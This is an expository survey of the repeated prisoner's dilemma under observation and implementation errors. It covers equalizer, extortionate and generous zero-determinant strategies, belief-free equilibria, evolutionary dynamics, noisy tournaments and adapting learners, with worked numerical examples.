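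Their method also gives the highest payoff at a fixed error rate. Imagine that X chooses an action and then fines Y an amount that depends on X's signal. X may not pay Y a bonus, and Y must end up indifferent between cooperating and defecting. X does best for Y by cooperating, charging nothing after a good signal, and charging (T − R)/(1 − 2η) after a bad one. A cooperating Y pays this fine with probability η and earns

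R − η(T − R)/(1 − 2η).

This equals the upper limit that Mamiya and colleagues derived for an equalizer's target. In the example game at an error rate of 0.1, the fine is 0.625 and Y earns 0.9375.

The method also allows equilibria in which a player strictly prefers one action in some rounds. In the example game, these equilibria can't raise the average payoff of two patient players above 0.9375. One player can earn more than that, but only at the other's expense. So if the two players share the gains equally, no belief-free equilibrium gives them more than equalizers do.

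### Does anyone have a reason to follow such an equilibrium?

If X uses an equalizer, Y gains nothing by using one too. Ely and colleagues prove that two players can use strategies from different belief-free equilibria of the same type and still be in equilibrium. At an error rate of 0.1, X could therefore use the equalizer that gives Y 0.9375 while Y uses the one that gives X 0.0625. Neither could gain by changing strategy, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to select the fair outcome over this one.

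*Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) bases a formal objection on this weakness. Suppose that nearly everyone uses the generous tit-for-tat equalizer and a few players always defect. Both kinds of player earn 0.9375 against an equalizer. Against a defector, another defector earns 0 while an equalizer loses 0.3125, so the defectors do better overall. Heller proves that no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable unless it repeats an equilibrium of the one-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means constant defection.

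One reply is that indifference is common in game theory. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time also leaves the opponent indifferent, yet this is a sensible prediction of average behaviour. Heller accepts that the usual tests of stability may be too strict for this reason and proposes a much milder one, which a strategy fails only if a series of successful invasions can lead from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. Belief-free equilibria with any cooperation fail even this test in the prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is evolutionarily stable and defectors can directly invade most of the known equilibria.

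A better defence of equalizers is that they work in the same way whether the two players' errors are independent or correlated. Heller cites a proof by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, in general, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in the monitoring structure. Other equilibria depend on what each player infers about the other's signals, and a slight change in how the errors are related can invalidate those inferences. Heller takes the two results together to suggest that constant defection is the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that withstands changes in both monitoring and opponents.

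This defence does not cover changes in patience. If a generous tit-for-tat player sets F for a discount factor of 0.9, an opponent with a discount factor of 0.95 strictly prefers to cooperate, and the equilibrium no longer holds. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* examines equilibria whose strategies remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. If the players' errors are independent, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect in every round.

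Players can have a strict incentive to cooperate if their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 and both players always misread the same rounds. Both start by cooperating and then play win-stay lose-shift. After a shared error, both see a bad signal and defect. In the next round, unless they err again, both see that the other defected and return to cooperation. They cooperate in 90% of rounds in the long run and earn 0.9 each. A player who defects when the strategy calls for cooperation gains 0.5 immediately, but raises the chance of mutual defection in the next round by 80 percentage points, which lowers their expected payoff in that round by 0.8. Following the strategy is therefore strictly better when a player's discount factor is above 0.625.

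This equilibrium yields slightly less than the equalizer's 0.9375, but both players have a reason to stick to it. It works because each player can tell what the other is about to do. If only Y had misread the opening round, Y would defect in the second round while X cooperated. The players' ability to coordinate on punishing and forgiving therefore depends heavily on correlation. According to Heller, work by George Mailath and Stephen Morris shows that equilibria of this kind survive when the correlation is nearly perfect, provided the strategies have bounded memory.

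Communication can also help. Olivier Compte, Michihiro Kandori and others constructed equilibria in which players publicly report their private signals. The players strictly prefer to play as the equilibrium requires and are indifferent only about whether to report truthfully, which Heller argues is enough for a weaker form of stability. Heller's paper left open whether any equilibrium could make cooperation stable without communication when errors are independent.

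### What longer memories and other punishments achieve

The loss of 0.0625 in the best equalizer equilibrium does not shrink as players become more patient. It arises because X reacts to each bad signal separately, and one in ten signals about a faithful cooperator is bad. A player who waits and judges many signals together can punish far fewer innocent opponents.

According to Ely and colleagues, Matsushima used this idea before the 2019 paper. Players divide the game into long review periods and repeat one action throughout each. At the end of each period, X counts the bad signals to decide whether to cooperate or defect in the next. In a review of 1,000 rounds at an error rate of 0.1, a constant cooperator produces about 100 bad signals and a constant defector about 900, so X will almost never confuse the two.

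An opponent who defects only occasionally is hard to detect. If X tolerates 500 bad signals, Y can defect in hundreds of rounds without being caught, but if X tolerates only 100, many cooperators fail the review. Matsushima showed that X can set the limit slightly above the number expected from a cooperator, so that cooperators almost always pass but one more bad signal still has some chance of making Y fail. That chance becomes small in a long review, but the punishment for failing lasts a whole period, so it grows as the review gets longer. With suitable punishments, the most profitable way to cheat is to defect throughout, which X is almost certain to detect.

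As players become more patient and reviews longer, payoffs approach those of full cooperation at any error rate below one half. The proof requires independent errors, because otherwise Y might learn from its own signals during the review whether it was about to pass, and adjust. These strategies still rely on indifference between one review period and the next, and Heller sketches how the instability result extends to them.

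Later work relaxed the requirement of independence. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* proves that patient players can approach full cooperation without communicating, even if their signals are inaccurate and correlated. The result holds when players learn more about the other's signal from their own action than from their own signal. Matsushima also cites a more general folk theorem by Sugaya, under which sufficiently patient players can reach a wide range of payoffs despite imperfect monitoring, including payoffs close to those of full cooperation.

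In all these results, patience increases while the accuracy of monitoring stays fixed. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, study patience and monitoring together and derive an upper bound on how strong players' incentives can be. The bound depends on how much players discount the future, how precise their monitoring is and how much their payoffs vary in equilibrium. Clever strategies therefore can't make up for every combination of impatience and poor perception.

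A different kind of punishment can help impatient players. Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors*, add a third action to the game. It gives its user the same payoff as cooperating but leaves the other player worse off by an amount α. Since punishing costs no more than cooperating, players are willing to punish for one round after each signal of defection and then return to cooperation. A player who defects gains T − R at once, so the strategy is an equilibrium when

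α ≥ (T − R)/[δ(1 − 3ν)],

where ν is the probability of each of the two possible wrong signals.

With the example payoffs and ν = 0.05, patient players need an α of 0.59, and both earn 0.97. Players with a discount factor of 0.3 need an α of 1.96. Hilbe and colleagues show that full cooperation in the ordinary game requires a discount factor above 1/3, so it would be impossible at 0.3 even without errors. Players in this equilibrium are still indifferent between cooperating and punishing, but they strictly prefer either to defecting if α is above the minimum.

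## Do they survive in evolving populations?

In an evolving population, players who earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators. A strategy that is not an equilibrium can still persist if the strategies that displace it don't last either. Without errors, generous strategies do well, while extortionate ones survive only in special settings. Observation errors make generous players more vulnerable because unconditional cooperators can then invade, and once these are common, defectors can invade too.

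### Why extortioners do badly against each other

When two players both use the extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0), they eventually defect in the same round. Since p4 = 0, neither ever cooperates again, and both earn nothing. An extortioner therefore does best while it is rare. It earns 1.2 against unconditional cooperators, who earn 1 against each other. As extortioners spread, they meet each other more often and their advantage shrinks. When they make up one third of the population, both types earn 0.8, and above that share the cooperators earn more.

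Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give the general ratio for donation games. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, the two types coexist at c(χ − 1) extortioners for every b + c cooperators. Steeper extortion raises the share of extortioners, because each one gives the cooperators a lower payoff. The mixture doesn't last if other strategies appear. In the example, a defector would earn 1 in this mixture, while everyone else would earn 0.8.

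Very small populations are an exception. Suppose one newcomer joins N − 1 extortioners and earns s above the mutual-defection payoff from each of them. Each extortioner gains χs from its match with the newcomer and nothing from its other N − 2 matches, so its average gain is χs/(N − 1). The extortioners earn more than the newcomer only if N − 1 is smaller than χ. When the slope χ is 3, the population can have at most three members.

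Observation errors don't change this limit, because they raise the baseline for both sides equally. At an error rate of 0.1, the strategy nearest to extortion at slope 3 still coexists with unconditional cooperators, making up one third of the population.

### The case against ZD strategies

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2013) tested how ZD strategies fare when success depends on the whole population. They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and assumed that players observed every move correctly. Their main example was (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), an equalizer that holds every opponent's payoff at 2.

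This equalizer beats win-stay lose-shift in direct play, earning about 2.45 to its opponent's 2. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two equalizers earn only 2 each. Adami and Hintze modeled the competition with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. Win-stay lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction from every starting share they tried. Unconditional defection also wins against the equalizer, because a defector earns 1 against another defector, while the equalizer earns only 0.75 against a defector.

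Simulations of 1,024 players, each of whom played eight randomly chosen others, closely followed the equation when averaged over 40 runs. In further simulations where strategies could mutate, populations that began with the equalizer evolved within about 500 generations into a forgiving cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). Without mutation the equalizer slightly outperforms this cooperator, but mutation keeps undermining it because a mutated equalizer is usually no longer an equalizer.

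Adami and Hintze also considered ZD players who recognize each other by a tag and cooperate among themselves. These players can displace defectors once they exceed 20% of the population. If the opponents also learn to recognize their own kind, the required share rises to 69%, so Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived.

Their evidence is convincing for extortioners and for the equalizers they examined, but weak for generous strategies. They expected including the remaining ZD strategies to make little difference because these would mostly raise the opponent's payoff, but that turned out to be an advantage when the opponent is often a copy of oneself.

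### Extortion as a step towards cooperation

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund agreed that extortion isn't the final outcome in a large population, but found that it can help cooperation start. They used an error-free game with twice the payoffs of the example game. In each step, one player compared payoffs with another and was more likely to copy the other's strategy the more that strategy earned.

When only unconditional defection and win-stay lose-shift were available, defectors made up most of the population most of the time. A lone win-stay lose-shift player loses to defectors because it tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection. Extortioners with slope 2 earn exactly what defectors earn, so they can spread by chance. Once they have replaced most of the defectors, win-stay lose-shift earns more than the extortioners and takes over. Tit-for-tat can also make this takeover possible.

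Hilbe and colleagues next allowed every memory-one strategy. They introduced ten million random mutants, one at a time, and measured how long the population stayed close to each kind of strategy, relative to how many strategies of that kind there are. Extortioners, equalizers and ZD strategies as a whole did better than chance only in very small populations. With their parameters, extortioners lost this advantage in populations of more than about ten players. Larger populations moved towards win-stay lose-shift and earned more on average.

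Extortion can also last when the two players come from separate populations, since extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they first gained by defecting. The hosts then evolved extortion, the symbionts adapted by cooperating, and the hosts obtained more than 90% of the surplus. Hosts that evolved as quickly as the symbionts would have been tempted to defect against them once they cooperated, which would have removed the symbionts' reason to cooperate.

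This advantage should largely persist despite observation errors, because symbionts still gain by cooperating with a near-extortionate host. With these errors, a symbiont that rarely cooperates may earn more than its host, but natural selection favours symbionts that earn more than other symbionts, whether or not they also earn more than their host.

Extortioners face a further difficulty in populations where players interact only with their neighbours. Adami and Hintze point out that offspring usually live near their parents, so a strategy that does badly against itself suffers even more. Yet several of the spatial studies cited in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) found that extortion could promote cooperation on networks, as it does in well-mixed populations. That paper examines how players who refuse to give in to extortion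 can suppress it and protect cooperation.

### Generous strategies in finite populations

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the ZD strategies that the earlier studies had neglected. They used the same payoffs as Hilbe and colleagues and likewise modeled no errors. In 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players that began with extortion and could adopt any ZD strategy, the average baseline κ rose from P to R.

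Their analysis depends on whether a newcomer X has more than a 1/N chance of replacing a resident strategy Y. Let s_XY be X's payoff against Y, and define the other payoffs in the same way. If payoffs have only a weak influence on who copies whom, Y is robust against X when

(N − 2)s_XX + (2N − 1)s_XY ≤ (N + 1)s_YX + 2(N − 2)s_YY.

Suppose Y is exactly generous, so that s_YY = R. The most dangerous newcomers cooperate fully among themselves, so that s_XX = R as well. If such a newcomer earns R − l against Y, then Y earns R − χl, because Y bears χ times the loss. Substituting these values leaves

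χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The largest slope that passes is 1.73 in a population of 10 and 1.97 in a population of 100, and it never reaches 2. This limits how generous a robust player can be. The slope of 3 in the earlier examples passes against plain defectors in populations of six or more, but it is too generous to pass against every possible newcomer.

Stewart and Plotkin also proved that some robust generous strategy can replace any ZD strategy whose baseline is below R, provided N is above 2. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance, except when the population was very small. Because chance alone would put populations in that tiny region so rarely, the figure doesn't mean that most players were generous at any given moment. It does show that a subset of ZD strategies was very successful,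 even though the class as a whole performed poorly.

Win-stay lose-shift is not robust by this test, and Stewart and Plotkin identified a strategy that can replace it. In competitions among a few well-known strategies, the winner depended on the population size, the mutation rate and the set of competitors. Generous ZD strategies did especially well when mutations were frequent.

*The Geometry of Zero-Determinant Strategies* (Chen, Wang and Fu, 2022) studies populations that evolve through very small mutations, again without errors. Every nearby strategy earns the same against an equalizer, so selection has no direction there. But only some equalizers are stable. Those that give opponents the full reward R are unstable, because a small shift to one side of the equalizers leads the population further away from them. A cooperative population of equalizers is therefore easily disturbed even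 when no one misreads a move.

### What observation errors change

In the simulations by Adami and Hintze, by Hilbe and colleagues, and by Stewart and Plotkin, players never misread each other. Chance affects only their moves, imitation and strategy mutations. Mamiya and Ichinose noted in 2019 that only Hao and colleagues had considered errors for strategies that enforce payoff lines. Neither Mamiya and Ichinose's paper nor Hao and colleagues' simulates a population. No published study appears to have tested ZD strategies in populations with observation errors.

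The closest evidence comes from research on reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move. In a donation game every reactive strategy satisfies the ZD condition, so studies of tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat with errors are also studies of ZD strategies. Mamiya and Ichinose mention earlier findings that generous tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift remain successful against various evolving opponents under noise.

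If the players' errors are independent, two memory-one players who misread each other behave exactly like two accurate players who use the corresponding effective strategies. The payoffs calculated without errors therefore still apply to any pair of strategies, as long as both remain possible under noise. But exact generosity, which Stewart and Plotkin found to be so successful, is no longer possible.

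Errors also weaken win-stay lose-shift, the most successful strategy in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. At an error rate of 0.1 with independent errors, its effective strategy is (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Two such players earn 0.756 each in the example game, while a defector earns 0.75 against one of them. Above an error rate of about 0.103, defectors earn more and can invade.

Up to that point, win-stay lose-shift has an advantage that near-generous strategies lack. An unconditional cooperator earns only 0.25 against it, so cooperators cannot spread and make it easier for defectors to invade. Near-generous players who use (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25) earn more among themselves (0.8125) than win-stay lose-shift players do, but neither strategy can invade the other. A near-generous newcomer earns 0.54 among win-stay lose-shift players, and a win-stay lose-shift newcomer earns 0.72 among near-generous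 ones.

Errors also affect how well extortion works as a step towards cooperation. The strategy nearest to extortion at slope 3 loses 0.0375 per round to a defector, so extortioners no longer spread among defectors purely by chance. They have a slight disadvantage until they make up one third of the population, and an advantage after that. Under weak selection the two effects nearly cancel, so a single extortioner in a population of N has close to a 1/N chance of taking over. Tit-for-tat does better. Its strong response gives it a larger payoff against its own kind, so selection favours it over defectors in any population of at least five players.

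### Near-generous players, cooperators and defectors

A population of three types illustrates how cooperation can break down under noise. At an error rate of 0.1, let n be the share of near-generous players who use (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25), u the share of unconditional cooperators and d the share of unconditional defectors. Their average payoffs are:

- near-generous players: 0.8125n + 1.0375u − 0.1625d
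- unconditional cooperators: 0.8875n + u − 0.5d
- unconditional defectors: 0.4875n + 1.5u

If everyone else is near-generous, a cooperator earns 0.8875 and the others earn 0.8125. Cooperators therefore spread until only one third of the population is near-generous. Both types then earn 0.9625. A defector who arrives then earns 1.1625, so defection spreads.

Under the replicator equation, the near-generous players' payoff exceeds the population average by

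(0.0375u − 0.1625d)(1 − 3n).

This is zero whenever n is one third. If defectors invade when cooperators and near-generous players are exactly in balance, they replace the cooperators while the near-generous share stays the same. The population approaches a mixture of one third near-generous players and two thirds defectors, in which both earn 0.1625. A few more defectors would then lead to universal defection, while a few more near-generous players would let cooperation recover.

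The line n = 1/3 divides the possible mixtures into two regions, and defectors always take over in the region below it. Neither of the other types can then invade, because a near-generous player loses 0.1625 against defectors and a cooperator loses 0.5. If all starting mixtures were equally likely, five ninths would end in universal defection.

Above the line, the population cycles. When defectors are common, near-generous players earn more than average, so their share of the population grows. Once it exceeds five ninths, cooperators earn more than defectors, and the defectors decline. When few defectors are left to punish, cooperators gain on the near-generous players. Once the near-generous share falls below five ninths again, defectors start to recover.

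All three types earn the same when n = 20/36, u = 13/36 and d = 3/36, or about 0.56, 0.36 and 0.08. The cycles around this mixture are closed, because the quantity

u¹³d³(3n − 1)²⁴/n⁴⁰

stays constant as the population changes. Over a full cycle, the average shares are those of the central mixture and the average payoff is 0.8125. That is exactly what the population would earn if everyone were near-generous, so the invasions do not reduce long-run payoffs as long as the cycle continues.

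Large cycles are risky, though. A population that starts with 98% near-generous players and 1% of each other type eventually falls to about 34.3% near-generous, which among 100 players is only about one player above the dividing line. The replicator equation describes an infinite population, which never crosses that line, but a small random fluctuation would be enough to push a finite population across it.

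The cycles also depend on near-generous players being able to observe and remember the other's moves without lowering their own payoffs. If doing so lowers their payoffs even slightly, the line n = 1/3 is no longer a barrier, because the share of near-generous players falls whenever the population reaches that line. Populations can then cross it only towards defection. The closed cycles become outward spirals, and universal defection is the only lasting outcome.

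### The same cycles when actions fail

This pattern also arises with implementation errors. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator*, found it among tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, all of whom make such errors. An intended cooperation fails with probability ε, and an intended defection turns into cooperation with probability kε.

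They too found closed cycles above a dividing line and universal defection below it. When players don't discount the future, the line lies at a tit-for-tat share of

[c/(b − c)] × (k + 1)ε/[1 − (k + 1)ε].

Both kinds of failure are equally likely when k = 1. In the example game, tit-for-tat players then need a share of 1/8 at an error rate of 0.1, 1/3 at 0.2 and 3/4 at 0.3. The required share reaches 1 at an error rate of one third, the same rate at which a ZD player can no longer reward cooperation.

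Tit-for-tat's numbers are exactly the same whether actions fail or are misread. Failures also affect the unconditional players, but with these three types they only shrink every payoff difference by the same factor. At an error rate of 0.1, the population follows the same path with failed actions as with misread ones, at four fifths of the speed.

The formula also applies to the near-generous population. At an error rate of 0.1, near-generous players withhold cooperation from a cooperator 7.5% of the time and cooperate with a defector 32.5% of the time. Replacing (k + 1)ε with the sum of these rates, 0.4, again gives a dividing line of one third. Deliberate forgiveness thus has the same effect on the population as accidental cooperation. Compared with tit-for-tat, it raises the average payoff over a cycle from 0.5 to 0.8125, but also raises the share of reciprocators needed to resist defectors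 from 1/8 to 1/3.

The two kinds of failure need not be equally common. If defectors never cooperate by accident, so that k = 0, two tit-for-tat players in an endless game eventually defect forever, because no error can restore cooperation. This can't happen in the standard observation model, since players sometimes mistake a defection for cooperation.

Brandt and Sigmund also describe how, in games without errors and with a limited expected length, the shares of tit-for-tat players and unconditional cooperators drift at random when there are no defectors. Frequent invasion attempts by defectors can protect cooperation, because each failed attempt removes some unconditional cooperators before they become too numerous. Errors give unconditional cooperators an advantage, so they no longer spread only by chance. Even so, Brandt and Sigmund show that the average share of defectors becomes very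 small as errors become rare.

### Can any slope resist both cooperators and defectors?

Stewart and Plotkin's test gives a similar result for finite populations. At an error rate of 0.1, selection favours the replacement of the near-generous strategy by unconditional cooperators in every population of more than six players, and by defectors only in populations of fewer than six.

Changing the slope does not solve the problem. In the example game, a ZD strategy's payoffs against itself, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors depend only on its slope and baseline. With these payoffs, the test gives a threshold slope for each population size. The strategy resists cooperators only if its slope is at or above the threshold, and resists defectors only if its slope is at or below it. The threshold is 3 for six players, about 8.1 for 100 and 9 for a very large population. At any other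 positive slope, either cooperators or defectors have more than a neutral chance of taking over.

This happens at every error rate above zero and at every baseline that errors allow. A gentle slope requires a strong response to signals, so when two copies of the strategy meet, one mistaken punishment leads to more. A cooperator who doesn't retaliate then earns more than they do. With a steep slope, the response is weak, and defectors lose too little by defecting. Without errors, a cooperator has no such advantage over exact generosity, because two generous players never punish each other.

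The test assumes weak selection and considers one newcomer at a time, so it doesn't measure how often each strategy would appear over many invasions. If errors are rare, unconditional cooperators have only a small advantage, and near-generous players may remain common for a long time. Finding out how long they last in a population that can produce every memory-one strategy would require simulation.

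### Noisy tournaments

Computer tournaments test strategies against a fixed set of opponents, without letting successful strategies multiply. Tit-for-tat won both of the best-known tournaments, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code for the second tournament's 63 entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, with tit-for-tat winning 63% of the repetitions.

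They then added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, still without noise. The generous ZD strategy ZD-GTFT-2, which has slope 2 and plays (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), came first with an average score of 2.834 per round. Tit-for-tat came fourth with 2.812. Other ZD strategies were spread across the ranking. Most entries were cooperative, which suits a generous strategy.

ZD strategies did worse in a larger tournament of 272 strategies, where none placed in the top 16. Most of the leaders came from evolutionary algorithms or similar training methods. They cooperated with each other but exploited weaker opponents, which an exactly generous player cannot do.

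Knight and colleagues also ran tournaments in which each intended action had a 1% or 5% chance of being reversed. These are implementation errors, so the tournaments don't directly test what happens when players misread each other. With 1% noise, the average cooperation rate among Axelrod's original entries fell from 75% to 65%, and the winner cooperated slightly less than average. In the larger field, the best of the original entries came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%. The discussion of the noisy tournaments focuses on these older entries and doesn't single out any ZD strategy.

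ZD-GTFT-2 should still cope with noise better than tit-for-tat. With 1% of actions reversed, two copies of it earn about 2.93 each per round in the long run, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players. But in a tournament with hundreds of different opponents, a strategy's score against itself has little effect on its overall score.

A longer memory can help in such a field. Otto Borufsen's entry, which finished third in the original tournament, usually behaves like tit-for-tat but has rules for escaping from mutual defection and from alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it also checks whether the opponent seems random or mostly uncooperative, and if so it switches to defection. A memory-one player cannot make this check because it remembers only the previous round. With 1% noise, Borufsen's entry ranked tenth among the original entries, ahead of tit-for-tat.

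## Does extortion or generosity work on an opponent who learns?

A player who keeps adjusting its strategy to earn more ends up cooperating fully with an extortionate or generous opponent, as long as that opponent never changes strategy. This should remain true when the players misread each other's actions independently, but learning can then take far longer. If the extortioner also adapts, extortion may no longer benefit the extortioner, and two players who both learn selfishly usually end up defecting.

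### Why a selfish learner cooperates

When X enforces a line with a positive slope in the example game, Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round, but Y may not know this. Suppose Y starts with a memory-one strategy (q1, q2, q3, q4), numbered from Y's own point of view, and keeps any small change that raises its payoff. Y could get stuck at a strategy that no small change improves, even though full cooperation would give it a higher payoff.

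Press and Dyson conjectured from simulations that a gradually improving opponent can always find a way to full cooperation with an extortioner. Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, summarize a stronger result that Jing Chen and Aleksey Zinger proved in 2014. Chen and Zinger define an adapting path as a smooth series of changes along which Y's payoff keeps rising, and which ends only where no small change would raise it further. Suppose X uses any ZD strategy with a positive slope, and the payoffs satisfy

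2P < T + S < 2R.

Then every adapting path ends with Y cooperating in every round and earning the most it can get against X.

The main step is to show that raising any of Y's four probabilities never lowers Y's payoff:

∂s_Y/∂q_i ≥ 0 for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

For example, if Y tosses a coin in every round against the extortioner (0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0), X cooperates in 30% of rounds. Both players therefore cooperate in 15% of rounds, and Y cooperates alone in 35%. Raising q1, Y's probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation, by one percentage point adds 0.15 percentage points to Y's overall cooperation. Since full cooperation earns Y 0.4 more than full defection, ∂s_Y/∂q1 is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. Similarly, ∂s_Y/∂q2 is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.

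For other strategies the sign is less obvious, because Y's later moves depend on what happens now. If Y tends to defect after mutual cooperation, for example, cooperating in this round may cause Y to defect more later. Chen and Zinger had to show that such reactions never outweigh the initial gain. They wrote the derivative of X's payoff, which rises and falls with Y's, as a positive multiplier times two factors. Each factor is linear in each of Y's other three probabilities, so it takes its extreme values where each of these is 0 or 1, and checking those eight corners is enough to determine the sign. The check succeeds if p1 ≥ p2 and p3 ≥ p4, which every ZD strategy with a positive slope satisfies, and if the payoffs meet the condition above.

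An extortioner and a generous player with the same slope reward Y's cooperation equally, so a learner who considers only its own payoff has no more reason to resist one than the other.

### Learners who discount the future

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extends the theorem to players who discount the future. It keeps the condition on the payoffs and requires a discount factor above the minimum (1/3 in the example game) that allows a positively sloped line.

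Y now has a fifth probability, q0, of cooperating in the first round. The derivatives for q1 to q4 are still never negative, but the one for q0 can be, because cooperating first may lead to outcomes after which Y's current strategy defects. In one simulation, q0 fell before rising to 1. Any such fall is temporary, because the other four probabilities can rise whatever q0 is, and once they have stopped rising, the derivative for q0 is positive.

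Every adapting path therefore ends with q0 = q1 = q2 = 1, so Y opens with cooperation and keeps cooperating whatever X does. q3 and q4 can end at any value, since they apply only after Y defects. If X also opens with cooperation and always cooperates after mutual cooperation, q0 = q1 = 1 is enough to keep Y cooperating.

In two of their simulations of the example game, Y learns by always changing its strategy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest. With a discount factor of 0.99, X opened with defection and then played (0.75, 0.25, 0.5, 0), and Y needed 247 steps to finish learning. With a discount factor of 0.34, X played tit-for-tat, also opening with defection, and Y needed 9,841 steps. Always cooperating earns Y about 0.49 more than always defecting in the first case but only 0.01 more in the second, so Y's steps are much smaller in the second case.

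### Does the theorem survive misperception?

Mamiya and colleagues left this question open in 2021, and Miyagawa and colleagues name observation errors as a natural next step. For independent errors, a positive answer follows from the existing results, although this is an inference and not a theorem from either paper.

Let f1 to f4 be Y's effective strategy. With independent errors, Y's payoff is the error-free payoff against X's effective strategy, with f1 to f4 in place of q1 to q4. Since q1 has weight 1 − η in f1 and weight η in f2, the chain rule gives

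∂s_Y/∂q1 = (1 − η) ∂s_Y/∂f1 + η ∂s_Y/∂f2.

X's effective strategy is a ZD strategy with a positive slope, so the existing theorems apply to it, and neither derivative on the right-hand side is negative. The same holds for q2, q3 and q4.

At an error rate of 0.1, suppose Y again tosses a coin in every round, now against (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0), the strategy nearest to extortion at slope 3. Both players cooperate in 18.75% of rounds, and Y cooperates alone in 31.25%. Y therefore cooperates and receives a good signal in 20% of rounds, and cooperates and receives a bad one in 30%. The derivatives for q1 and q2 are 0.08 and 0.12, which are closer together than the error-free values of 0.06 and 0.14 but have the same sum.

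An adapting path can also end only at full cooperation. In the discounted game, the formulas of Miyagawa and colleagues give a zero derivative with respect to f only if the outcome in question never occurs. Under noise, q1 affects what Y does after both outcomes in which Y has cooperated, so the derivative with respect to q1 can be zero only if Y never cooperates. In that case, Y would gain by raising q3 or q4.

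Errors make the learner more forgiving. When nobody errs, an exactly generous X never defects after mutual cooperation, so Y can settle on a strategy that would still punish a defection. Under noise, a near-generous X sometimes defects by mistake. Y earns more by cooperating after these defections than by punishing them, so it learns to cooperate unconditionally and would have no defence if a defector replaced X.

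The condition on the payoffs applies to expected payoffs, which noise can change if the raw payoffs stay fixed. In a donation game, the condition still holds as long as mutual cooperation has a higher expected payoff than mutual defection. With raw payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition fails at an error rate of 0.2, but at that rate X can no longer enforce a positive slope above about 0.17 anyway.

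Correlated errors need a separate argument. After mutual cooperation, the probability that both players cooperate again is

e1f1 + (ξ − η²)(p1 − p2)(q1 − q2).

The second term is zero if errors are independent, because ξ then equals η². Otherwise Y's payoff depends on both the two effective strategies and how Y's reactions to signals coincide with X's. X still enforces the same line, so full cooperation remains Y's best reply in the example game. There is still no proof that small improvements always lead Y to full cooperation.

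### How long learning takes

On an adapting path, Y is assumed to know exactly what every nearby strategy would earn. A player who has to find this out by experiment sees payoffs that vary from round to round, and misperception makes the experiment harder.

A high error rate forces X to use a steep slope, which leaves Y little to gain from cooperating. On a line with slope χ in the example game, full cooperation earns Y 4/(3χ + 1) more than full defection. A higher error rate also makes Y's payoffs more variable. If the expected payoffs stay fixed, Y's payoff after a good signal is higher than after a bad one by 1.5 when there are no errors, 1.875 at an error rate of 0.1, and 3.75 at 0.3.

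Suppose Y cooperates at random in 50% of rounds, then in 60%, and compares its average payoffs. The table shows roughly how many rounds Y needs at each rate before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

| X's strategy | Error rate | Slope | Y's expected gain per round | Rounds needed at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion: (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0.04 | 1,550 |
| Nearest to extortion: (0.75, 0, 0.75, 0) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.04 | 3,400 |
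| Tit-for-tat: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 13 | 0.01 | 270,000 |

At an error rate of 0.3, tit-for-tat gives Y the strongest possible incentive, so no other strategy X could choose would make the lesson much easier to learn. Y could learn faster by recording how X responds to each of its moves instead of comparing totals, but Y would first have to suspect that X is responding to them.

### Where learners get stuck

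The payoff condition in the theorem is necessary. Mirani and McAvoy simulated learners in prisoner's dilemmas that violate it, without observation errors. With T = 7, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1, players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by mutual cooperation. Against a ZD strategy with slope 1, learners reached the best outcome, 2.79 for each player, from 84,247 of 100,000 random starting strategies. From the rest, they stopped at a payoff of 2.67 or at mutual cooperation, which gives 2.

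With T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the pair earns more in total when both defect (6) than when only one cooperates (5). Mirani and McAvoy tried 100 ZD strategies with slopes from 1 to 20. Against every one, some learners ended in mutual defection, on average in about 15% of runs.

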